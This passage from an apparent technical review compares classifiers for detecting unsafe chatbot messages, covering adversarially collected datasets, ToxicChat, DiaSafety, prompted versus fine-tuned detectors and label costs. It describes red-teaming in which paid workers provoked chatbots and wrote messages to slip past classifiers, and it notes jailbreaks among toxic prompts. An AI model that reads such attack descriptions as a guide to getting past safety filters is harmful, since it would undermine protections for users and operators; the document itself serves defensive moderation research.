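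Retraining also made new attacks harder. Workers got 74% of the messages they submitted past the classifier in the first round, but 18% in the third, after it had been retrained twice. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the F1 scores, because the classifier had not been trained on those attacks. But some of the robustness came from flagging messages more readily. On Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 82% with the original classifier to 86% with the final one, while precision fell from 85% to 71%.

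The safe and offensive messages also came from different writers doing different tasks. An encoder may have learned to recognize the task as well as the offense, which would make every score in the lower four rows somewhat higher than it would be on real conversations.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues directed the attacks at chatbots instead of a classifier. Workers held 14-turn conversations in which they tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people verified the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. The chatbots wrote a third of the offensive messages. Agreement on whether a message was offensive was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

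A 256-million-parameter classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments and the 2019 messages had an F1 of 61.0 on the new conversations. A model more than twice as large scored 60.7, and adding Reddit posts and chat labelled by an existing classifier raised its score to 61.5. Training on the new conversations as well raised the larger model's F1 to 80.8, while its scores on the older tests fell by no more than two points.

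Xu and colleagues also put the classifiers to work as filters. When a filter flagged a message from either side, the chatbot changed the subject. People then judged the chatbot's replies in 180 adversarial conversations:

| Filter | Acceptable replies under attack | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | |
| Trained on older data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Trained on the new conversations as well | 94.4% | 0.3% |

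The two filters differ by only 13 replies under attack, but the better one also interrupted ordinary chat less often. Lowering the threshold alone could not have produced both improvements, so the matching data must have made the classifier better at separating safe from unsafe messages.

### Transfer from other text to chatbot data

People paid to provoke a chatbot may not write like its ordinary users. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TOXICCHAT*, instead sampled messages that users had sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation. Of the 10,166 messages, 7.1% are toxic. About a quarter of the toxic ones are jailbreaks, meant to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. Some of the others are polite, such as a request ending in "Thanks!" for a ranking of races by IQ.

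Four of the researchers labelled the messages themselves. They agreed on 96% of a trial set of 720. Because so few messages were toxic, they would have agreed on about 87% by chance, so kappa was about 0.71 if the 96% is an average over pairs of annotators. To save effort, they ran the messages through Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, and treated those with very low scores as non-toxic without reading them. In the trial, this would have missed one of 48 toxic messages. Lin and colleagues report in a 2023 blog post, *ToxicChat*, that people labelled 5,634 messages.

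They calculated test scores only on messages that people had labelled, about 13% of which are toxic. Their best classifier has an F1 of 72.1 on these messages, but its F1 over all messages would probably be lower. It would be about 65 if the classifier raised false alarms as often on the messages filtered out before labelling as on the labelled ones, but the filtered messages are probably easier to classify.

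Existing tools detected toxic messages poorly. OpenAI's 2023 moderation tool had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of 11.7%, for an F1 of 20.6. Perspective, at its recommended threshold, caught 2.7% of toxic messages. A lower threshold would have caught more, but in the trial Lin and colleagues found no threshold that separated toxic from harmless messages well. HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, caught 77.3% of toxic messages, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic, a lower share than flagging at random would give.

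To find out how much the training data mattered, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder on different datasets. They used RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but longer pretraining. They tested every version on ToxicChat and averaged five runs for each dataset.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HSTA | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
| Jigsaw | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
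| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| RealToxicPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

ConvAbuse, the best of the older datasets, is the most similar to ToxicChat because it consists of conversations with chatbots. Combining it with the other five lowered F1 by nine points, so more labelled text from other sources did not make up for a lack of text from the right one. The difference was even larger on jailbreaks, where the encoder trained on ToxicChat caught 83.5% and the one trained on the combined data caught 5.1%.

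The gap persists in models newer than those of 2023. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained DeBERTa, a newer encoder, on the 2024 release of ToxicChat and on two other collections of prompts, AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix. They also built LEG, a version of DeBERTa that learns to mark the words that make a prompt unsafe. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained LR-Guard, a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on the same three collections. The table gives F1 on ToxicChat by training set.

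| Model | ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 86 million parameters | 76.6 | 57.1 | 57.9 |
| DeBERTa, 304 million | 74.5 | 61.2 | 59.3 |
| LEG, 304 million | 78.6 | 70.0 | 61.7 |
| LR-Guard, 8 billion | 83.7 | 70.4 | 69.3 |

Training on the same collection used for testing raised scores by 9 to 19 points over training on the better of the other two. Mismatched data lowered scores in both directions. The smaller DeBERTa scored 87.2 on WildGuardMix when trained on it and 65.1 when trained on ToxicChat. All three collections consist of prompts for chatbots, so the difference between social media and chat can't be the whole explanation. The collections also differ in how their annotators defined unsafe content and in how common and how contrived the unsafe prompts are. AEGIS2.0, for example, includes synthetic attacks.

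Some of the gap may come from the threshold for flagging a message. The 86-million-parameter version of LEG, trained on ToxicChat, caught 89.5% of unsafe messages, but only 54.1% of its flags were correct, so its F1 was 67.4. When Islam and Surdeanu chose the threshold on separate validation data, F1 rose to 75. They used untuned thresholds in their main results to keep the comparison with other models fair. An operator with a few hundred labelled messages could therefore recover part of the loss from mismatched training data by tuning the threshold, without retraining the model.

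Model size mattered less than the data. A 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 model, trained on ToxicChat, scored 82.2, almost as high as LR-Guard, which has ten times as many parameters. OpenAI's moderation tool has also improved, from 20.6 in 2023 to 61.4 for its 2024 version. The test data changed between the two measurements, but the 2023 score is clearly out of date.

The most direct evidence on transfer for sexual content comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained a classifier to recognize sensitive topics by labelling Reddit posts according to the forum where they appeared. They tested it on conversations in which pairs of workers discussed an assigned topic. F1 was 88.1 for politics and 87.5 for religion but 45.5 for NSFW content, where the classifier caught 32% of the examples. The workers' NSFW category included relationships and dating, and the researchers suspected that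 those conversations had little in common with posts on NSFW forums. A classifier trained on explicit posts would probably also miss the early, less explicit part of a sexual conversation with a chatbot.

### When the rest of the conversation helps

Dinan and colleagues ran a fourth round in which workers continued an existing conversation. The classifier had already been retrained three times, but 77% of the submitted messages got past it, about the same share as in the first round. Workers could now write messages that were offensive only in context, such as telling a speaker who loved to read that reading the menu doesn't count.

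All 5,181 unsafe replies in DiaSafety, a dataset of 11,492 pairs by Sun and colleagues, are of this kind. Most pairs come from Reddit. The others come from existing datasets, such as one of medical consultations, and from chatbots given messages likely to provoke unsafe replies. The researchers trained one RoBERTa classifier for each of five categories of harm and combined their predictions, using the one with the highest confidence if several classifiers flagged the same reply.

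| Category | Pairs | Source of labels | F1 with the message | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | 1,521 | People, kappa 0.50 | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Ignoring a risk to the user's health | 1,940 | People, kappa 0.24 | 77.2 | 59.2 |
| Biased opinion | 2,210 | People, kappa 0.36 | 66.0 | 48.6 |
| Unqualified medical advice | 2,611 | Classifier | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Agreeing with a toxic message | 3,210 | Classifier | 94.5 | 80.9 |

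The overall scores of 84.0 and 70.6 are averages over these five categories and the safe class. People judged whether replies were unsafe in context for only three of the categories, with an overall kappa of 0.37. For medical advice and toxic agreement, which make up half the dataset, Sun and colleagues used classifiers that recognized advice and agreement. People checked 200 samples and confirmed 92% and 93% of these labels, respectively. These two categories also have the highest F1, perhaps because an encoder can relearn another classifier's rule more easily than human judgment. The encoder was less accurate on the three categories that people labelled, but it gained more from context there, with an average F1 of 76.1 with the message and 56.9 without it.

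Sun and colleagues also tested existing detectors on the simpler question of whether a reply was safe or unsafe. RoBERTa trained on DiaSafety reached a macro F1 of 85.7. Among the existing detectors, the classifier from Xu and colleagues scored highest at 66.5, followed by the one from Dinan and colleagues at 59.3 and Perspective at 58.3. Random guessing scored 50.8. The test was bound to be hard for the existing detectors because they had mostly learned to catch replies that are unsafe on their own, which DiaSafety leaves out. DiaSafety also covers some harms, such as medical advice, that were not counted as offensive when their training data was labelled.

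Earlier training on openly toxic text may even have hurt performance. Detoxify, a RoBERTa model trained on such text, scored 79.9 after further training on DiaSafety, six points below the classifier that Sun and colleagues built from plain RoBERTa. Their classifier combined five models, which may explain some of the gap. Sun and colleagues concluded that a service should use two detectors in sequence, one for replies that are unsafe on their own and one for replies that are unsafe in context.

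In ToxicChat, by contrast, adding the other side of the conversation made almost no difference. F1 was 72.1 from the user's message alone and 72.6 with the chatbot's reply added, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The two results are compatible because the annotators judged different parts of the conversation. In DiaSafety, they judged a reply, and the message before it showed what the reply was agreeing with or making light of. ToxicChat's annotators judged the first message of a conversation, so the only text to add was the chatbot's answer. A refusal suggests that the request was toxic, and a classifier that read only the answer reached an F1 of 63.3, but most of the information in the answer was already in the request.

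Across the four datasets, how much context helps varies with how the researchers selected the unsafe texts. The kind of F1 score differs between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Text judged | Selection of unsafe texts | F1 without context | F1 with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiaSafety | Reply | Had to look safe alone | 70.6 | 84.0 |
| Build it Break it Fix it, fourth round | Reply | Had to fool a classifier that read single messages | 59.0 | 66.4 |
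| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | Any message | No selection by context | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| ToxicChat | First user message | No selection by context | 72.1 | 72.6 |

Context would probably add less on a live service than the 13 points it added on DiaSafety, because many unsafe replies on a live service are unsafe on their own. The 2.5-point gain on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue is probably a closer estimate, although those conversations were also hostile by design. An average also hides the cases where context matters most. A reply that encourages a suicidal user may contain no alarming words, and an operator may care more about catching that reply than about catching many swear words.

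A classifier also has to be able to use the context. In the fourth round of their study, Dinan and colleagues found that BERT gained 3.7 points when they placed the earlier conversation before the reply, and 7.4 points when they used BERT's segment vectors to mark which part to judge. A simpler classifier, fastText, averages the vectors of all the words, which mixes the words of the reply with those of a much longer and mostly harmless conversation. Its score fell from 37.1 to 23.6 when they added context.

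Xu and colleagues found that their classifier gained little from reading more than one earlier message. Its F1 on their validation data was 76.6 with only the message being judged, 80.0 with one earlier message, 80.6 with three, and 80.4 with five. However, the classifier had to be trained with the same number of messages it would receive in use. A classifier trained on single messages dropped to 66.5 when it also received three earlier ones, and one trained with three earlier messages dropped to 67.9 when it received none.

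### No comparison with a prompted model

None of these studies compared a fine-tuned encoder with a strong language model given a careful prompt. The first three predate ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages that their annotators had overlooked, but did not report its accuracy as a detector. The two 2026 studies compared their models with OpenAI's moderation tool and other models fine-tuned for safety. Later work ran prompted and soft-prompted models on some of the dialogue datasets.

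The 20-point gains don't measure how fine-tuned classifiers compare with prompted models. An encoder trained on other data may fail because the wording is unfamiliar or because its training labels followed a different policy. A prompt can fix the second problem by stating the policy, for example that medical advice counts as unsafe. It is harder to put familiarity with the wording, or the annotators' unwritten habits in borderline cases, into a prompt, so fine-tuning on matching labels should keep an advantage there. These experiments measured the effects of wording and policy together, so they don't show how much of the 20 points a good prompt would recover.

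The encoders also had an easy test, because ToxicChat's training and test messages are random halves of the same two weeks of traffic to one chatbot, labelled by the same four people. A service that trains on this month's conversations has to classify next month's, when users have found new jailbreaks and the policy may have changed. Dinan and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their classifier trained on ordinary offensive messages scored 88.0 on similar messages but 13.7 on the attacks that workers had devised by the third round.

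## Prompting and tuning compared on the same dialogue data

### Few-shot prompts, BERT and soft prompts

In 2023, Mozes and colleagues ran prompted and tuned models on the dialogue tests that Dinan, Xu and their colleagues had built. Their main model was the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Its few-shot prompts contained 6 or 12 randomly drawn labelled messages, half of them offensive. They also trained soft prompts for it, which are vectors placed before the input, on 10 to 2,000 labelled messages. They ran each experiment with three random draws and averaged the results. The BERT scores come from Dinan and colleagues, who had fine-tuned the model on all 24,000 training examples for each test. The table gives F1 on the offensive class.

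| Test | Best few-shot prompt | BERT, 24,000 examples | Soft prompt, 80 examples | Soft prompt, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial messages | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Multi-turn dialogue | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, last two messages | 0.54 | | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, last four messages | 0.54 | | 0.65 | 0.70 |

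On single messages, PaLM prompted with at most a dozen examples matched a BERT model trained on 24,000. The comparison on adversarial messages somewhat favored PaLM, because workers had written those messages to get past BERT classifiers. On multi-turn dialogue, PaLM scored ten points below BERT. This version of PaLM had been trained to continue text, not to follow instructions, so it had to infer from a few examples that it should classify only the last message, using the earlier ones as context. BERT had been trained on thousands of examples of this task, and its input included segment vectors that marked the message to classify.

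The prompt did worst on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, with an F1 of 0.54. About 40% of the messages in that dataset are offensive, so a detector that flagged every message would score slightly higher, at 0.57.

The tuned large model beat both BERT and the few-shot prompt. The comparison with the prompt is better controlled, since the same frozen model produced both scores. The soft prompt was trained on more labelled examples, but the ability to use them is part of its advantage, because 80 examples would not fit into a written prompt. The comparison with BERT does not isolate the effect of the method, because the tuned model is also more than 500 times as large. It does show that a large model needs much less labelled data. Dinan and colleagues' BERT reached 83.3 on ordinary messages after training on 8,000 messages (800 offensive and 7,200 safe), while the soft prompt reached 87 with 80 messages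 in total.

Model size also affected the results of soft prompting. Mozes and colleagues tuned T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. With 80 examples, it scored 0.18 on ordinary messages, the same as a detector that flags every message when a tenth of them are offensive. With 2,000 examples, it scored 0.90 on ordinary messages and 0.91 on adversarial ones, equal or close to PaLM's scores, but only 0.48 on multi-turn dialogue.

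Full fine-tuning of an encoder did better in one comparison, on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Xu and colleagues' classifier, trained on all of the roughly 5,000 training conversations, scored 80.8 in 2020, about eleven points above the best soft prompt. So a tuned PaLM needs few labels to beat an encoder on the 2019 tests, but it may not beat one on long hostile conversations when an operator has tens of thousands of labelled messages.

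### A small classifier on a chat model's first token

Soft prompting changes what goes into a large model. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, trained a classifier on what comes out. Toxic messages raise the probability that a chat model will begin its reply with a token such as "Sorry" or "Cannot", even when it goes on to comply. Their detector, MULI, reads the probabilities of all possible first tokens and gives the message a score

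$$s = b + \sum_t w_t \,\text{norm}\!\left(\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary, $p_t$ is the probability that the reply begins with token $t$, and "norm" rescales each value to a common mean and spread. Training on labelled messages sets the weights $w_t$ and the constant $b$. It minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_t |w_t|$, which pushes most of the weights close to zero. Refusals are a nuisance when an operator prompts a model for a verdict, but here they supply the signal. A service that already runs the chat model pays almost nothing extra for the detector.

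Hu and colleagues built MULI on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and trained it on 5,082 ToxicChat messages. The test half has 362 toxic and 4,721 harmless messages.

| Detector | Recall at a false positive rate of about 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 71.8% (at 1.4%) | |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 51.7% | |
| Llama Guard | 49.7% | 5.2% |
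| OpenAI moderation tool | 39.0% | 6.1% |

At GPT-4o's false positive rate of 1.4%, MULI caught 86.7% of toxic messages, 15 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered only "Toxic" or "Not Toxic", so it had no stricter setting. If 1% of a service's messages are toxic and the error rates carry over, about a third of GPT-4o's flags would be correct. With MULI set to a 0.1% false positive rate, about 81% of its flags would be correct, but it would catch fewer toxic messages than GPT-4o.

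GPT-4o's rates correspond to an F1 of about 76. The small DeBERTa encoder that Islam and Surdeanu trained on ToxicChat scores about the same, at 76.6, while LR-Guard, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, scores higher, at 83.7.

GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it had to judge whether content was toxic without a definition in the prompt. ToxicChat also counts jailbreaks as toxic, even polite ones, and they make up 91 of the 362 toxic test messages. MULI could learn this from its training labels, but GPT-4o had no way to infer it from the prompt. GPT-4o missed 102 toxic messages. If half of them were jailbreaks that a clearer prompt would have caught without extra false alarms, its recall would have been 86%, about the same as MULI's. The experiment therefore compares training on 5,000 labels with a prompt that omits the labeling policy, and including the policy would probably have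 narrowed the gap.

The results at 0.1% also depend on very few messages, since 0.1% of 4,721 is fewer than five. One of the highest-scoring messages that ToxicChat's annotators considered harmless was "Tell me something risque", and another asked for suggestive lines to send to a partner. Both flags would be correct under a policy against sexual content. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited disagreements with ToxicChat's labels and reported many borderline cases of erotica and harassment on which published policies differ. Relabelling a few messages could therefore change every score in the right-hand column.

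On a second set of real chatbot prompts, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, GPT-4o caught 92.2% of toxic messages and MULI caught 97.2%, both at a false positive rate of 6.1%. The gap is only five points, probably because fewer of these prompts are ambiguous. MULI also lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, as fine-tuned encoders do. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, training it on ToxicChat instead of LMSYS-Chat-1M reduced its recall on the LMSYS prompts from 66.9% to 31.3%.

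The method depends on the underlying chat model's safety training. A version built on GPT-2, which has no safety training, caught 9.4% of ToxicChat's toxic messages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If an operator's chatbot permits sexual role-play, the model may no longer lean towards refusing messages that the detector should catch.

### Accuracy, speed and cost in gaming chat

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, compared a wider range of methods on messages from players of the game Dota 2. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and DialoGPT, a generative dialogue model with 345 million parameters, on 2,613 messages from the same dataset. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with no examples (zero-shot), with the same five randomly chosen examples each time, and with the five labelled messages most similar to the one being classified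 (retrieval). Their cheapest detector turned each message into a vector, or embedding, and applied a linear classifier trained only on Wikipedia comments.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Seconds per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 94.3% | 0.94 | 0.10 | $5 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 91.0% | 0.87 | 1.1 | about $1,400 |
| GPT-4, retrieval | 88.0% | 0.83 | 1.3 | about $1,650 |
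| GPT-4, five fixed examples | 83.0% | 0.75 | 1.1 | about $1,400 |
| Embeddings, linear classifier | 80.8% | 0.74 | 0.035 | $0.50 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 79.0% | 0.72 | 0.7 | $1,400 |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 67.4% | 0.59 | 0.16 | $5 |
| GPT-3.5, retrieval | 67.0% | 0.65 | 0.9 | $1,650 |
| GPT-3.5, five fixed examples | 67.0% | 0.65 | 0.7 | $1,360 |

DistilBERT's lead over GPT-4 is less certain than it looks in the table. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen tested the GPT models on only 100 messages to save money, and the other detectors on 654. GPT-4 made nine errors with the zero-shot prompt, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. Toxic messages also made up 32% of the smaller set, while DistilBERT's reported precision and recall imply that they made up about 45% of the larger one. If the larger set had also been 32% toxic, DistilBERT's F1 would be about 0.92,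 which is still higher than GPT-4's.

The difference in running cost between DistilBERT and the GPT models is much larger than any plausible error in the estimates. The estimates are rough because they put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at nearly the same price, although OpenAI charged far more for GPT-4, and prices have changed since. DistilBERT trained in 49 minutes on an ordinary processor, where it classified ten messages a second.

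Fine-tuning did not help every model. DialoGPT was trained on the same data as DistilBERT but scored 27 points lower, not far above the 55% it would have reached by labelling every message clean. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen trained only 0.44% of its weights, for two passes through the data. They suggest that a model built to generate replies is less suited to classification.

Training on a different kind of text also hurt the embedding classifier. Its flags were correct 94% of the time, but it caught only 61% of toxic messages, perhaps because the Wikipedia comments it was trained on don't contain insults in gaming slang. GPT-3.5 flagged too much, including harmless game terms and complaints about how someone had played.

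### Model size and tuning in emotionally unsafe text

In both of the last two studies, the tuned and prompted models came from different families. Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, used only Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They had GPT-3.5 turn each of about 15,900 mental-health posts into three image descriptions: one hopeful, one distressed but without explicit harm, and one with explicit harm. These texts are not dialogue, and their labels come from the instructions given to GPT-3.5 rather than from human annotators.

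The models had to sort the texts into safe, borderline and unsafe, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Parameters | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy with three examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| 3 billion | 50.9% | 78.0% |
| 8 billion | 48.7% | 80.6% |
| 70 billion | 66.1% | 87.4% |

The smallest model, when given nine examples, beat the largest model, which was seventy times its size but had no examples. "Borderline" has no fixed meaning, so the examples probably helped by showing what GPT-3.5 had treated as borderline.

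In a second task, the models had to name the type of harm in an unsafe text. On the three most common types, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 84% when prompted with one example per type. Fine-tuned DistilBERT also averaged 84%, and the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama averaged 86%. With a few-shot prompt instead of fine-tuning, the same Llama model averaged 33%, because it recognized every text about suicide but none about drugs or violence. The fine-tuned Llama thus matched a prompted model 70 times its size while using less than 2 gigabytes of memory.

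The tuned models may have had an unfair advantage, because GPT-3.5 generated both the training and test texts. Pinzuti and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can exploit stylistic patterns in model-generated text. The small tuned model might not match the large prompted one on messages written by people.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

PaLM, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are all several generations old. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research on hate speech and emotion in which general-purpose models with few-shot prompts matched fine-tuned specialist models. On Reddit moderation, however, *SLM-Mod* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models with fewer than 15 billion parameters consistently beat GPT-4o, mostly because they caught more violations, and that adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt did not close the gap.

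Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested eight prompted models on 766 Reddit posts, of which three annotators had labelled 14.6% toxic. The prompt contained the annotators' definition and their rules for borderline cases, for example that criticism of an AI company is toxic only if it is rude. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, reached an F1 of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.72 against the final labels. The annotators' kappa with each other, before they discussed their disagreements, was 0.69 on the half of the sample from communities devoted to the conflict over AI, which contained most of the toxic posts. A prompted model with a full definition thus agreed with the final labels about as well as the annotators had initially agreed with each other. A tuned detector could score higher by learning how the annotators settled their disagreements, but much of the gain would be specific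 to those annotators.

These are posts rather than dialogue, GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model for comparison. Fine-tuning has also continued to help newer models. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports the share of texts that each model classified correctly under every policy in its prompt. The share was 32.5% for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, 46.3% for its fine-tuned version, and 43.2% for the larger general-purpose gpt-5-thinking.

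A stronger model won't necessarily do better on every dataset. In the gaming study, GPT-4 was 12 points more accurate than GPT-3.5, but *Watch Your Language* (2023) reports only marginal gains in toxicity detection from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Stronger models should interpret slang and irony more accurately, but they can't infer that a dataset's annotators counted polite jailbreaks as toxic and let mild erotica pass.

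On this evidence, prompted models have probably narrowed the gap with fine-tuned classifiers when the prompt states the policy fully, but they have not clearly closed it. A decisive test would compare LR-Guard or MULI with a late-2026 frontier model prompted with ToxicChat's full labelling rules, at the same false positive rate.

### Prompt wording and the choice of examples

Researchers widely report that small changes to a prompt can change a model's verdicts, as *ToxiTwitch* (2026) notes before testing prompts on live-stream chat. None of the dialogue comparisons above varied the wording alone, so they don't show how much better wording would improve scores. They do show that the same prompt can produce very different verdicts from different models. Zhang and colleagues used an identical prompt across models on 766 posts, of which 112 were toxic. GLM-4-32B flagged about 58 posts and GPT-5-mini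 about 220. GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, but half of its flags were wrong. An operator who switches models therefore has to test the prompt again, even if the policy hasn't changed.

Examples greatly improved results on the emotionally unsafe texts but worsened them in gaming chat. This is probably because a model can recognize insults without examples but needs them to identify what GPT-3.5 would label borderline. Three of the five fixed gaming examples were toxic, which may have biased GPT-3.5 toward flagging messages as toxic. It flagged 61 of the 100 messages with the examples and 43 without them. Increased flagging can't explain GPT-4's decline, because GPT-4 flagged 35 messages either way, of which 29 were correct without the examples and 25 with them. GPT-4 did better with retrieved examples than with the fixed ones, but still slightly worse than with none.

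Mozes and colleagues also found that few-shot results varied considerably with the examples drawn, more than soft-prompt results did. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that researchers usually pick their few-shot examples by hand after repeated trials. An operator facing a new kind of abuse has to use whatever examples users happen to have reported. But when Balashankar and colleagues trained soft prompts on only five examples, those prompts also did much worse if the five were very unlike one another and close to types of abuse the model already knew.

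A prompted detector also needs labelled messages for testing, even if not for training, because nobody can predict which prompt will work. A hundred messages are too few to choose between good prompts, because at 91% accuracy they leave an uncertainty of about six points either way. With 1,000 messages, the uncertainty falls to about two points either way.

### How many labels tuning needs

The number of labels at which tuning overtakes prompting depends mostly on which model is tuned and which one is prompted.

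| Tuned model | Prompted model | Labels needed to overtake it |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, soft prompt | PaLM 62B, few-shot | At most 80 in four of five dialogue tests |
| MULI on Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 10 |
| MULI on Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o, zero-shot | At most 2,000 |
| T5 XXL 11B, soft prompt | PaLM 62B, few-shot | 500 to 2,000 on single messages, more than 2,000 on conversations |
| DistilBERT | GPT-4, zero-shot | Perhaps 2,613 |
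| BERT | PaLM 62B, few-shot | At most 24,000 on conversations, more on single messages |

Large models need few labels because their earlier training already covers most of what the labels would add. MULI, the extreme case, caught 60.8% of ToxicChat's toxic messages at a false positive rate of 1% after training on ten messages, only one of them toxic, compared with 51.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 2's safety training had already taught the model which requests to refuse, so the ten labels only had to connect refusals with toxicity. MULI's detection rate rose slowly with more labels, to 65.8% with 100 messages and 73.8% with 2,000. An encoder such as DistilBERT has no such safety training and seems to need a few thousand labels from the right source to compete with a prompted GPT-4.

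The counts understate the work of labelling. Mozes and colleagues made half of each training sample offensive, so their 80 examples include 40 offensive ones. If 7% of a service's messages are toxic, as in ToxicChat, an operator would have to read about 570 random messages to find 40 toxic ones, or 4,000 if only 1% are toxic. Mozes and colleagues also used up to 500 more labelled messages to choose which version of each soft prompt to keep. An operator who wants a false positive rate of 0.1% also needs several thousand harmless messages to set the threshold, however few examples the detector was trained on.

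Five examples are too few for either prompting or tuning. Balashankar and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 62B to recognize four kinds of toxicity in Wikipedia comments and tested it on a fifth, holding out each of the five kinds in turn. Its AUROC on the new kind averaged 0.73. Five random examples of that kind raised it to 0.75 in a few-shot prompt and to 0.77 with a soft prompt. The researchers then trained the soft prompt on the five examples plus the 100 labelled comments from the four known kinds that most resembled them, and the average rose to 0.90. In a similar experiment on moral judgements, adding 100 random comments from the known kinds made almost no difference, so the gain came from the resemblance and not from the extra data alone. The five kinds of toxicity overlap a good deal, so reusing labels is easier here than it would be for a harm unlike any that the service already tracks.

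## Training on labels written by language models

A researcher can train an encoder on labels written by a language model instead of paying people to label thousands of messages. CensorChat is the main dataset of this kind for NSFW dialogue. Its classifier had an F1 of 0.73 in the 2023 version and 0.87 in the 2024 version, but most of that gain probably comes from the make-up of the second test set. The labels in both test sets also come mainly from GPT models, so other studies are needed to show how well such classifiers match human judgement.

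### The two versions of CensorChat

For the 2023 version, Qiu and colleagues collected conversations from a platform where people talk with virtual versions of well-known figures. They split the conversations into single utterances and into pairs of a user's message and the chatbot's reply. They used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to label about 72,000 of these texts as NSFW or SFW ("safe for work") for training. Their prompt defined neither term. They also used a setting that made the model's output partly random, so a borderline text could have received a different label on a second try.

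Qiu and colleagues took more care with the validation and test texts. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 each label every text. Where the labels differed, they asked the models to re-read their answers and correct any mistakes, a step they call self-criticism. People then checked the texts on which the models still disagreed.

A BERT classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels caught 96% of the NSFW test texts, but only 59% of its flags were correct. It missed about 55 of the 1,369 NSFW texts and flagged roughly 900 safe ones. In their discussion, however, Qiu and colleagues describe more missed texts than false alarms.

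For the 2024 version, Qiu and colleagues took texts from several role-play platforms and removed duplicates. Four small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters each, labelled every text. A label was kept only if at least three of them agreed. ChatGPT labelled the rest, so the hardest texts depended on a single answer from one model. GPT-4 then labelled the 4,000 validation and test texts. Where its label differed from the existing one, it was prompted to criticize its own answer and give a final verdict, which replaced the old label.

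| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | Sexual, violent, profane, hateful or suggestive | Pornographic |
| Training texts | 71,997 | 122,111 |
| Share labelled unsafe in training | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Test texts | 10,767 | 2,000 |
| Share labelled unsafe in testing | 12.7% | 38.4% |
| BERT's precision | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| BERT's recall | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| BERT's F1 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

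### The same classifiers at the same base rate

Both classifiers wrongly flag about 10% of safe texts. The precision scores differ mainly because the second test set has three times the share of unsafe texts. The base-rate formula gives the precision each classifier would have at other base rates if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

| Share of unsafe texts | 2023 precision | 2023 F1 | 2024 precision | 2024 F1 |
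|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.4% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 12.7% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
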